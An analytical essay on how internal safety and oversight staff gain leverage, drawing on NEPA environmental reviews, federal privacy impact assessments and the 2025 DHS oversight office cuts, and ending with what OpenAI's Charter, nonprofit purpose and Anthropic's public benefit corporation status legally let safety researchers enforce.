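A cloud seeding project planned by the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity agency, shows why managers feared delay. Comments on the draft environmental impact statement required so much new analysis that the season ended before the final statement was ready. The agency could go ahead only if the Council on Environmental Quality waived the usual 30-day wait after a final statement, but the council refused and the project was abandoned.

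A scenic road over Elk Mountain in New Mexico took longer to stop. The federal Economic Development Administration claimed that the road's benefits would slightly exceed its cost. It based this claim partly on a mail survey of local merchants with a 5% response rate, and partly on multiplying a tourist's usual daily spending by the road's capacity. The agency ignored criticism of this estimate. While officials wrote several statements and defended the road in court, inflation raised its cost, and the state's governor and finance board refused to pay their share of the increase.

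Delay was a particularly strong threat in the 1970s because prices were rising so fast. But not every objection caused delay. Friesema and Culhane found that agencies frequently dismissed comments that merely stated a preference, but needed time to answer a detailed technical critique. An analyst can therefore help a project's opponents by supplying the technical detail.

### Allies in other agencies

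Georgetown Creek in Idaho is a documented case of a warning that changed the outcome. The Soil Conservation Service planned a small watershed project there, and commentators objected that it would leave too little water in a trout stream. The objection didn't persuade the Service. But the project's local sponsors also needed a right-of-way permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, and officials there accepted the objection. They made the permit conditional on maintaining the fishery, which led to the project's cancellation.

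The objection was the same in both agencies. It succeeded at the bureau because the review had made it available to the bureau's officials, and the bureau could withhold something the sponsors needed.

In Andrews's survey, managers at the Service named comments from other federal agencies as the most frequent cause of postponements and the second most frequent cause of significant changes. Corps managers attributed nearly three-quarters of their NEPA-related changes to pressure from outside the federal government, including state and local reviews, public controversy and the courts. Analysts at the Service were therefore probably helped most by allies in other federal agencies, such as biologists, while analysts at the Corps had more to gain from critical press coverage or legal action.

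Allies could also help before anyone published a statement. Andrews (1976) reported in *NEPA in Practice* that the prospect of critical public comments had led most agencies to consult each other informally much more, and much earlier, than before.

The Forest Service went further and encouraged critics of the projects it was reviewing. According to Friesema and Culhane, its officials would highlight a proposal's weaknesses in the draft statement and prompt likely commentators to write in. The comments "compelled" the agency to put stricter conditions on a developer than it could otherwise have imposed. The agency used this method to justify severe restrictions on access to mining sites in wilderness areas and to limit increases in timber harvesting that it had been directed to make. Its managers used outside critics much as Taylor's account suggests analysts would.

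### New professions

Stern and Mortimer (2009) write in *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies* that the wider mix of professions among agency staff is one of the few effects of NEPA that researchers do not widely dispute. Friesema and Culhane thought the new recruits mattered because they shared at least some of the values of the agency's critics and brought the disagreement with those critics into the agency itself. Biber, writing for Legal Planet, notes that one scholar found this happening at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

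Hiring environmental analysts did not ensure that agencies listened to them. Andrews warned that many environmental offices contained many members of the old professions under new labels. Most of these offices also had only an advisory role, outside the chain of managers who made decisions. In *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 16 people who worked on environmental impact assessment and 16 who worked on cost-benefit analysis, and found that an analyst's place in the agency affects how the analysis is done. A biologist on the project team can argue about where to build a dam, while one in a separate office may be asked to describe the effects of a site already chosen.

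The analyst's discipline also mattered. In the statements that Friesema and Culhane read, natural scientists often cited the technical literature and reported studies carried out for the project, while social effects were covered by a list or a claim about jobs. Friesema and Culhane knew of no statement that proposed a way to reduce a social harm, and only one that hinted at it, by suggesting group plans for lower-income visitors to a ski resort. A Bureau of Reclamation official joked that finding out "whether a cowboy can shovel coal" would settle most of the questions of researchers studying the social effects of coal mining.

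Sociologists and biologists worked under the same statute, but sociologists had much weaker enforcement to rely on, because neither the courts nor the council's guidelines had put much weight on social effects. This is about the closest the early research comes to showing what enforcement added within a single agency. The comparison is loose, because agencies employed few social scientists and social effects are often harder to predict.

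### Statements that justify a settled plan

Sceptics argue that an analyst's superiors have usually decided before she writes anything. Cortner (1976), in *A Case Analysis of Policy Implementation*, drew on the early academic studies, congressional hearings and reviews by government auditors to conclude that agencies had complied reluctantly and incompletely. The auditors had examined seven agencies and found that they did not make environmental impact statements an integral part of their decisions. Several research teams found that agencies wrote the statements to justify projects, when the plans were already difficult to change.

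Friesema and Culhane agreed about the statements and blamed the time and prestige that agencies had already invested in projects. The Corps took about ten years to go from planning a project to building it. In a draft statement for a dam in Wisconsin, it claimed that the reservoir would benefit air quality by flooding a pine grove and ending its "noxious emissions into the atmosphere".

The court-ordered review of the nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs came too late to be a serious inquiry into whether to build a plant on Chesapeake Bay. Construction had already begun when the court ruled, and by 1976 the plant was running. The review may still have affected how the plant operated.

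Cortner also reports a more discouraging argument from the legal scholar Joseph Sax. Sax thought an agency would choose whatever solution Congress was most certain to fund, and that its staff, consultants and sister agencies probably wouldn't challenge the choice. If Sax was right, giving the biologist a statute would make little difference, because her career would still depend on people who wanted the dam. Georgetown Creek is a counterexample for sister agencies, but it doesn't show whether anyone inside the Soil Conservation Service objected.

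Two decades later, people with experience of the law, including critics, made the same complaint about timing when the Council on Environmental Quality consulted them for *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). They said that the process often started too late and that agencies sometimes sought outside views only after they had effectively decided. Opponents then fought even worthwhile projects, and agencies responded by trying to write "litigation-proof" documents, which cost more but were not necessarily better.

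The council still called NEPA a success. It reported that managers who had learned to use the act found it easier to discourage poor proposals. The council's praise is probably weaker evidence than its criticism, because it oversees NEPA and was reporting opinions rather than measured outcomes.

Almost forty years after NEPA became law, Stern and Mortimer found that agency staff disagreed about what the NEPA process was for. They interviewed 25 people involved in NEPA work at the Forest Service, the National Park Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Corps, using 10 reviews as case studies. Some thought the process and the decision were the same thing, while others considered them entirely separate. Under the same statute, then, an analyst in one office might be helping to choose a plan while an analyst in another was writing up a choice already made. The sample was very small, and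 the researchers did not claim it was representative.

### Changes that leave little trace

Friesema and Culhane accepted most of the sceptics' evidence but argued that the quality of a statement is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. An agency that gives up on a project may never finish the statement, which opponents count as a victory. An agency determined to go ahead has a strong reason to repair the document. They also found that decisions were less likely to change where the statements had improved. Anyone who judges NEPA by reading final statements will therefore miss some of its successes, while still seeing many of its failures.

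Early redesign is the hardest success to see. Friesema and Culhane reported that agencies had begun to anticipate objections, adding protective measures to their proposals and dropping some proposals before the public heard of them. Suppose an agency biologist persuades an engineer in the first month to move a dam upstream of the spawning grounds, and two years later the agency publishes a statement defending the upstream site. A researcher who reads the statement will correctly report that it justifies a plan already made, but will have no way of knowing that the biologist helped choose the site.

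An analyst may have influenced earlier drafts of an environmental impact statement even if the final version advocates for the agency's project. The final version is not evidence that she did, because an agency that never listened to her would produce a very similar document. To show that she had influence, defenders of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) need to find the earlier drafts or people who remember them.

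The limited evidence suggests that environmental analysts influenced the details of projects more than what agencies chose to build. In *NEPA in Practice*, Andrews found that agencies had improved some designs and moved some projects, but he found little if any sign that NEPA had shifted their priorities away from dams, highways or nuclear plants. His 1971 survey could not have detected much early redesign, since many of the projects were already well advanced when NEPA passed. He expected that the rate of change might rise as agencies turned to newer plans, but that it would become harder to tell how much of the change was due to NEPA.

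Later case studies haven't settled the matter. Stern and Mortimer cite a 1990 study by O'Brien in which one NEPA process led the Forest Service to change its policies, while a similar process had virtually no effect on a similar policy at the Bureau of Land Management. They also cite Kaiser, who found in 2006 that public involvement made the Forest Service work harder at explaining its decisions but had relatively little effect on the decisions themselves. Both results are consistent with analysts having modest influence. The biologist can reasonably hope to get the fish ladder built, and sometimes to have the dam moved to a different site, but she is unlikely to make her agency less interested in building dams.

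### The missing comparison

NEPA bound all of these agencies at once, so nobody knows what they would have done without it. Stern and Mortimer say that working out how NEPA influenced a decision takes "a high degree of speculation" about what officials would otherwise have chosen. Environmental groups were already putting pressure on the Corps, and inflation helped stop the road over Elk Mountain. Some fish ladders would surely have been built without NEPA.

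Comparing projects from before and after NEPA would help, but the comparison would need to separate NEPA's effects from those of other environmental laws and the change in public opinion around the same time. It would also need to follow the projects after approval. Agencies often plan to monitor the environmental effects of their decisions but rarely complete the monitoring, according to work that Stern and Mortimer cite. So even where an analyst got a design changed, there may be no record of whether the salmon benefited.

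Andrews asked managers which projects had changed, and Friesema and Culhane counted decisions in which they had taken part as outsiders. Neither study listed the objections internal staff raised and checked whether anybody acted on each one. That would be the most direct measure of influence, but it would also have to include the objections that analysts decided were not worth making.

All of this research describes the procedure as it stood before 2025. Legal Planet's *NEPA and Democracy* (2025) reports that many of the procedures agencies have since adopted reduce the public's opportunities to take part in a review. If Taylor was right, analysts lose influence too, because outside groups are less likely to learn about a project in time to give its engineers a reason to listen to the analysts.

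## Why the same statutory duty worked in one department and not in another

In 2002 Congress applied NEPA's approach to personal data. Section 208 of the E-Government Act requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy an information system that holds data about identifiable people. The agency's chief information officer, or someone in a similar post, must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it where practicable. In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance requiring agencies to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, justify the final design and record which choices they had made because of the assessment.

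*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security carried out this duty when each wanted to put a radio chip in a travel document. Outside pressure was equally weak on both departments, so it cannot explain why the results differed. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court, and a judge had refused to make the Transportation Security Administration release its drafts. President George W. Bush had not kept the post of chief privacy counselor at OMB, so the work fell to a policy analyst with little power to challenge an agency.

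### Two radio chips

In February 2005 the State Department proposed a passport with a chip that would hold the bearer's details and photograph. A stranger with a hidden reader might copy the data without touching the passport (called skimming) or pick out the Americans in a crowd.

Officials had been discussing skimming since at least January 2003. Yet the department's privacy assessment was a page and a half long, did not mention the radio technology and identified no risks. The department did not order tests of the chip's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after it had finished the assessment. It also saw no need for encryption because the chip would hold only what was already printed on the passport's data page, even though the chip, unlike the page, could be read through a coat pocket.

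After criticism, the department added encryption, shielding in the cover and a code that locked the chip. The passport came out a year late. Bamberger and Mulligan note that the department never reconsidered whether a radio chip was the right technology. Critics won even these changes partly because a new passport required a formal rule, on which the public could comment. Agencies often buy information systems without making such a rule.

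Homeland Security planned to use radio tags in US-VISIT, a programme that recorded foreign visitors as they entered and left the country. The tags would go in the form that visitors carried across land borders and would hold only a number, which officials could match to a database record. The department's two assessments of US-VISIT, eight and 33 pages long, described how the data would move and who could see it, and paired each privacy threat with a countermeasure. Its privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and Bamberger and Mulligan report that later assessments and the design reflected the groups' concerns.

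In February 2007 the department dropped the tags because they could show that a form had left the country, but not that the right visitor had left with it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process greatly helped to reveal this problem. Their view is hard to confirm, since the tags had also proved unreliable in tests, which was reason enough to abandon them.

Homeland Security did more thorough work than the State Department, even though its legal obligation was weaker. OMB's guidance let agencies choose whether to assess systems that held data about foreigners, as US-VISIT did. The State Department's passport was for citizens, so this exception did not cover it.

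The contrast went beyond these two projects. In Senate testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2008), an advocacy group, said most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at agencies such as Homeland Security were 25 to 35. CDT had written to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in May 2007 to complain about the passport assessment and never received a reply.

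### What Homeland Security's privacy officer had

The 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security required it to have a privacy officer, the first federal post of its kind. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, appointed Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who had held a similar job at the Department of Commerce. She reported directly to Ridge and belonged to his senior leadership team.

The law also required an annual report to Congress on the department's effect on privacy, but did not make clear whether Kelly's superiors could edit it. Kelly thought they could not, and Ridge supported her. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, she kept both the department and the White House from controlling the content of her office's reports and assessments, although the annual report did go through a review. A programme manager who ignored her therefore risked Congress and the press hearing about it.

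At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy, along with many other duties. A career diplomat held that post until May 2005, when he became an ambassador, and it was then vacant for more than a year. Some of the civil servants who handled privacy from day to day had impressive experience, but none had Kelly's rank. They also lacked her reporting line to Congress, because officers of this kind sent their reports to their own department's inspector general.

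Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who had managed privacy in business. She placed privacy officers inside the operating divisions, including one for US-VISIT, where they could raise problems while the engineers could still change the design.

She then created some of the outside scrutiny that Congress and OMB weren't providing. At her request, Ridge set up an advisory committee in 2004, made up mostly of experts from companies and universities. It met every quarter, chose its own agenda and called in officials to explain their projects. The committee could not stop a project, but officials who expected its questions had a reason to work out the answers beforehand.

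Bamberger and Mulligan credit the committee with an important part in the depth of the US-VISIT assessments. This is doubtful for the two assessments they describe, because the department published them in January and September 2004 but did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee may have influenced later assessments. DHS's *Authentication of ePassports Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006) lists four more for US-VISIT between June 2005 and March 2006.

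Two other facts weaken the explanation. Much of the evidence for Kelly's influence comes from an interview with Kelly. Homeland Security was also new, so she could help shape its routines, whereas a privacy officer at the State Department would have had to change decades-old habits.

After Kelly left, the privacy officer in the same department had less influence, even though Congress had not removed the post and section 208 still applied. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, created a central policy office that drew authority away from the privacy office. Kelly's post was vacant for ten months and then went to Hugo Teufel, whom Bamberger and Mulligan describe as less activist, with little background in privacy policy.

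The duty did not work everywhere in Homeland Security. For fiscal year 2006, the department reported that 76% of its systems covered by section 208 had no complete and current assessment, the worst figure among the lagging agencies that Bamberger and Mulligan list. The State Department reported having assessments for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. Congress's auditors also found that Homeland Security had skipped the assessment for a data-mining tool called ADVISE. The duty worked well in one prominent programme, at a time when the department had a determined privacy officer and a secretary who backed her.

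### Influence and commitment

Kelly's office and the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties both fit Schlanger's description of an Office of Goodness. Schlanger argues that such an office has to maintain both its influence and its commitment. Managers ignore an office that loses its influence, and if it loses its commitment, its staff gradually adopt the managers' priorities and stop objecting, which is usually called capture. She was writing partly from her own time in government, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out.

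The civil rights office could investigate complaints but could not veto an operation. Its statutory duty is to receive and adjudicate complaints of civil rights abuses by the department, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. These might concern a Border Patrol agent's use of force or facial recognition at an airport. A complaint gives the office a reason to ask questions without a manager's request, and the answers leave a record.

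Congress later gave the department an Immigration Detention Ombudsman. The office takes complaints and also reports to Congress when the operator of a detention centre breaks the law, professional standards or its contract. An investigator there could warn a manager that a problem would appear in the next report, much as the biologist can warn her manager about a lawsuit.

An office can make itself harder to ignore by placing its staff inside the operating divisions, as Kelly did, but Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that this could weaken their commitment to the office's work. A privacy officer who works alongside the US-VISIT engineers needs their cooperation every day and may come to care about their deadlines. An officer in a separate building is less likely to adopt the engineers' priorities but easier to leave out of meetings.

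Outsiders can recognise lost influence more easily than lost commitment. Chertoff's new policy office plainly took authority from the privacy office, but it is much harder to tell whether a less activist officer has been captured or is saving his objections for the cases he can win.

Schlanger counts these offices as a form of "internal separation of powers". The comparison with the constitutional separation of powers is limited, because a president can't dismiss Congress, while the civil rights office and the Border Patrol answer to the same secretary, who can decide that one is obstructing the other.

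### The cuts of March 2025

On March 21, 2025, Homeland Security announced that it was cutting the civil rights office, the Immigration Detention Ombudsman and the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, who helps people with visa and work permit problems. The cuts covered nearly all their staff, more than 300 people. NHPR's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices* (2025) described them as part of a broader reduction in the federal workforce.

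The department also gave a reason that applied only to these offices. LAist's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices* quoted a spokesperson as saying that they had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles". The spokesperson also said that they "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to Newser, which cited the New York Times.

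That description of the job is hostile but partly accurate. Congress set up offices to investigate the department, and investigations take up managers' time. Some of the delay may have been pointless, but the department objected to the delay itself, and an office that never slowed anything down would have had no influence.

The department told employees to stop work immediately, without transferring open complaints and investigations to anyone else, according to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*. Democracy Forward's lawyers represent the side against the department in the case that followed.

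Three nonprofit organisations that use the offices on behalf of immigrants and border residents sued on April 24. They argued that the department had no authority to eliminate offices Congress had created, and that doing so violated the separation of powers and the Administrative Procedure Act. On May 23, the day the dismissals were due to take effect, Judge Ana Reyes declined to block them but ordered the department to post notices that the offices remained open, according to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, written by lawyers for the plaintiffs.

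The notices posted on the offices' web pages each stated that the office "continues to exist and will perform its statutorily required functions". Government Executive (2025) reported that the department was still going ahead with the layoffs.

The dispute then turned to whether the offices were doing any work. Reyes asked for updates on whether the department could advertise the vacant jobs. In June she asked about language in the 2026 budget that described the detention ombudsman as "eliminated in its entirety". But on July 11 she denied the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction as moot, meaning no live dispute remained for such an order to settle. In March 2026 she refused to reconsider.

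In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a final ruling and a permanent order that the offices perform their statutory functions. The department filed its own motion, which the plaintiffs oppose in Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Public Citizen listed no decision at the end of June 2026, and nobody appears to have reported one since. More than a year after the staff lost their jobs, no court is known to have decided whether a department may remove the staff of an office that Congress requires it to have.

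### A duty with nobody to carry it out

Homeland Security did all this without any change to the statutes. A law that requires an office to receive complaints doesn't by itself set how many people must read them. Once the department had promised to keep the offices open, the plaintiffs could no longer just point to an announced closure. They had to show that the offices weren't doing their work, which is harder to prove and can change from month to month.

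The statutes still give the plaintiffs grounds to sue, and they would let a later secretary restaff the offices without asking Congress to create them again. But neither benefit does much for detainees whose complaints were open in March 2025.

Other civil rights offices lost staff in the same period. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its attorneys, and that the Education Department moved to lay off nearly half of its civil rights office in a single day. These offices mainly enforce the law against schools, local governments and other outsiders, so their lawyers are not internal safety staff in the sense used here. But they were vulnerable in the same way, because an office with a duty to enforce a law can do little without people to investigate.

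A mandate is easier to enforce when people outside the department have their own rights under it. In April 2025 the watchdog group CREW sued over the closure of the office that handled records requests at the Centers for Disease Control. Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward* reports that the judge dismissed CREW's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws the Homeland Security plaintiffs rely on, but let its claim under the Freedom of Information Act continue. That act lets people who request records sue and gives judges broad power to design a remedy, so CREW could argue that closing the office amounted to a policy of violating the act. CREW has not yet won, as the judge had earlier refused to order the agency to assign enough staff and left the main question for a trial.

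The Department of Homeland Security lost in court over visits to detention centres. A clause in an appropriations law lets members of Congress visit unannounced, but in June 2025 the department began requiring seven days' notice. Thirteen House members sued. Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) reports that Judge Jia Cobb blocked the policy in December and that the department reissued it in January, claiming that it was using money from a different law. She blocked that version on February 2, and the department issued an identical one the same day. On March 2, 2026, she blocked the policy again until the end of the case, and the government appealed.

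The detention ombudsman's staff and the members of Congress were both checking on immigration detention. The staff lost their jobs, while the members have so far kept their access. This is partly because the secretary can't lay off a member of Congress, and partly because the department can obey Cobb's order just by letting members in, whereas it has to hire investigators to investigate complaints. The order doesn't make up for the loss of the staff, because a politician who visits a detention centre for an afternoon can't follow up hundreds of complaints.

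The State Department's passport shows that a statutory duty alone can achieve little when nobody has the time, rank and expertise to use it. The department produced a document that left out risks its own officials had discussed. A named office can supply such people, as the one at Homeland Security did under Ridge. But the office's power depends on the secretary, who can support it, move its authority elsewhere or dismiss its staff. Outside enforcers are much harder for a secretary to remove, though they can defend only rights a court will recognise. They also need information from inside the department, which is why Taylor thought that analysts and litigants depended on each other.

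A 2007 bill in Congress would have let Homeland Security's privacy officer see all of the department's documents and required a report whenever the department transferred or removed the officer. The reporting requirement would have deterred a secretary who wanted to sideline the officer quietly. It would probably not have deterred the department in 2025, which announced the removals itself and told reporters why.

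## What a mission charter or public benefit purpose legally requires

The privacy officer at Homeland Security could cite an act of Congress, but a safety researcher at an AI company often has to cite a text that her employer wrote and may be able to rewrite. How much that text helps her depends largely on whether anyone outside the company can enforce it in court, and nobody can do that with a mission charter.

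### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Keeping this promise would be extremely expensive, but OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A researcher who wanted to rely on this promise would struggle to show that it applied, because people at OpenAI could honestly disagree about every part of it. OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are. The Charter leaves the details to agreements with each rival, and it mentions a better-than-even chance of success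 within two years only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be".

She couldn't sue over the Charter either. It is addressed to the public, and reading it before she took the job didn't make it a contract with her. She also couldn't enforce its "fiduciary duty" to humanity, because no employee can sue on humanity's behalf.

Her best argument might be promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. She could say that she turned down a better-paid job because of the Charter. But she would need a much more definite promise than the Charter contains, and even if she won, the court would probably compensate her for the lost salary rather than change the launch date.

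If OpenAI breaks its Charter, the main consequence is therefore embarrassment, which companies can survive. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

OpenAI can also publish new principles that differ from its 2018 Charter. The set it issued in April 2026 leaves out the promise to step aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter is still on the company's website, so the researcher can quote it to argue against racing a competitor, but her head of product can respond with the 2026 principles, and no court will tell them which document to follow.

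### The nonprofit's charitable purpose

The purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has much more legal force, although the wording is almost the same. In 2025, *An Open Letter* quoted the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and prohibit it from advancing "the private gain of any person". The nonprofit holds its assets for this purpose, and a state attorney general can sue it for using them for a different one.

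Attorneys general act on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries because the beneficiaries are usually too numerous and loosely defined to sue for themselves. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and in California, where it is based. A letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees asked both to block the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. It argued that giving up control would breach a special duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries and would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the organisation's legal powers.

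The two attorneys general later accepted a restructuring on terms they had negotiated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he had won would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", as quoted in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

An attorney general can protect charitable assets by asking a court to recover misused money, remove directors or stop a transaction. It would be much harder to persuade a judge that launching a model two weeks early is a misuse of those assets. A safety researcher can send the attorney general evidence but can't make him open a case, and he is also responsible for overseeing the state's other charities.

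This purpose is also harder to avoid by amending the articles. A nonprofit's directors can amend them, but in California they generally can't use an amendment to redirect assets the nonprofit already holds for the old purpose. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so its staff can't use this route.

### The balancing duty

The certificates of incorporation of Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company each name a public benefit. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, and OpenAI's repeats the company's mission. An Anthropic researcher would probably quote the word "responsibly".

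Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code don't specify how much weight directors should give the public benefit when they balance it against the interests of stockholders and the people the company affects. A board could decide that an early launch would help stockholders a great deal and endanger the public only slightly. It would then have done the balancing, even if its safety researchers thought the danger was large. Section 101 of NEPA has the same weakness.

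The law also protects directors who balance competing interests badly. Under section 365(b), a director meets the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Such a decision would survive a challenge even if most safety experts would have waited, as long as some sensible person might have gone ahead.

The requirement that directors be informed gives the researcher slightly more support. If the board approved a launch without hearing that her team hadn't finished its tests, a stockholder could argue that the directors didn't know enough to balance the competing interests. That is a good reason to get her memo to the board. But once the directors have read it, they can overrule her, and they will have better legal protection than if she had stayed silent. An agency official who honestly studies a dam's effects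 on salmon before deciding to build it is in much the same position. In many companies, though, the board never votes on launches.

Directors are also unlikely to pay for a breach themselves. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), failing to balance the required interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create a conflict. A stockholder who won would therefore probably get an order directed at the company, but no money from the directors.

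People harmed by a model have no claim under the balancing duty, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. They might sue under other laws, such as product liability law.

OpenAI's certificate goes further than the statute. CNA reports that on safety and security issues the board must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests. This may be the most useful clause in any of the company texts for a researcher, who can cite it if a director objects that a delay will cost investors money. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model over security concerns, but CNA does not report whether the clause influenced that decision.

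It is less clear who could enforce the clause, and a court would have to decide. Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing duty, but a rule against balancing is arguably a different duty, with no such limit.

### What PBC status has changed so far

Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, and CNA found very few cases since then to guide their directors. In 2017, the online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC. No court appears to have held that a PBC's directors struck the wrong balance.

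A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that when a public benefit corporation (PBC) is for sale, its directors don't have to seek the highest price they can reasonably get, unlike directors of an ordinary company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference to Boston 25 News. Musk had offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. A PBC's board, he said, could have considered who the buyer was.

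The ruling gives directors more freedom without forcing them to use it, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, suggested when he called PBC status a flexibility. It can still help the researcher correct a manager who claims that the board is legally obliged to put investors first. The benefit is limited, though, because directors of an ordinary company can also postpone a risky product if they believe the delay is good for the business in the long run. PBC status matters most when safety would cost investors money that they would never recover.

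Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also said that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors will therefore have trouble claiming that they weren't warned, whether they complain that safety work delayed a model or that Anthropic neglected its purpose.

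Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead the American companies to rethink their guardrails.

PBC law contains one procedure, in section 366, which requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about how the company did against those standards, and an overall assessment. This is the closest the law comes to an action-forcing provision, but it is weak because the board chooses the standards, no outsider has to audit the results, and the company need not publish them unless its governing documents require it.

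A researcher might still find the reporting requirement useful. If she persuaded the board to adopt "every model finishes its safety tests before launch" as a standard, the directors would have to report facts about whether the company had met it. The report could reach stockholders two years after the launch that worried her, but a head of product who expected the report might be more careful with the next launch.

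### Who can sue Anthropic's board

Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the interests the statute lists, and section 367 excludes stockholders with small holdings. In the 2017 Delaware Code, the section had the heading "Derivative suits", meaning suits a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. It now covers every type of suit, so a small stockholder can't avoid the threshold by suing in her own name.

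Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 for Potential 2026 IPO*. The 2% threshold for a private company was therefore

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion.

Very few investors could have met it. Amazon and Google probably could have, since each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the November offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But both sell computing power to Anthropic, so they had little reason to sue it for launching models too quickly.

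The threshold fell on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's listing brought in the alternative test of $2 million. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day, at $97.17 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two percent of that is $26 billion, so the lower figure of $2 million applies, and at that price it takes

$2,000,000 ÷ $97.17 ≈ 20,600 shares.

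The listing cut the cost of qualifying to sue by a factor of nearly 10,000. The number of shares required depends on the price on the day the suit begins. At the offer price of $83, it would be about 24,100.

Many of Anthropic's employees could probably qualify. By Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and The Paypers expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the new wealth in the AI sector would reach everyone from early researchers to administrative staff. Employees who each own less than $2 million can combine their holdings, so 20 researchers with $100,000 of shares each would qualify together.

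Senior staff can own far more than the threshold. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (2026), reported in a *Form 4* notice to the securities regulator that he sold 830,000 shares on November 27 at around $90 to $92 each. He still had about two million, including some restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. At $90 a share, his remaining holding was worth more than $180 million.

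Section 367 refers to shares that the plaintiffs own, so an employee's unexercised options and stock units that haven't yet turned into shares seem not to count. The lock-up that stops most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days shouldn't matter, because they still own the shares. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must also have been a stockholder when the board made the decision being challenged. She usually has to ask the board to bring the case itself, or show why asking would be pointless.

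A company's own documents can add limits. Many Delaware companies require stockholders to sue in Delaware, although a certificate or bylaw can't close the state's own courts to claims like these. A contract the employee signed to receive her shares could be a bigger problem, because Delaware courts have enforced some promises not to sue that stockholders made in signed agreements. An Anthropic researcher would need to check her equity agreement as well as the certificate before relying on section 367.

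She may also not want to sue the board of the company that pays her, and a researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares stands to lose money if a launch slips or a lawsuit frightens investors. Former employees who have kept their shares are more likely plaintiffs. So are outsiders, since an advocacy group with $2 million can now buy enough stock to challenge decisions the board makes after the purchase. The group would need to know what the directors had heard before they decided, which is the kind of information internal safety staff have and outsiders lack.

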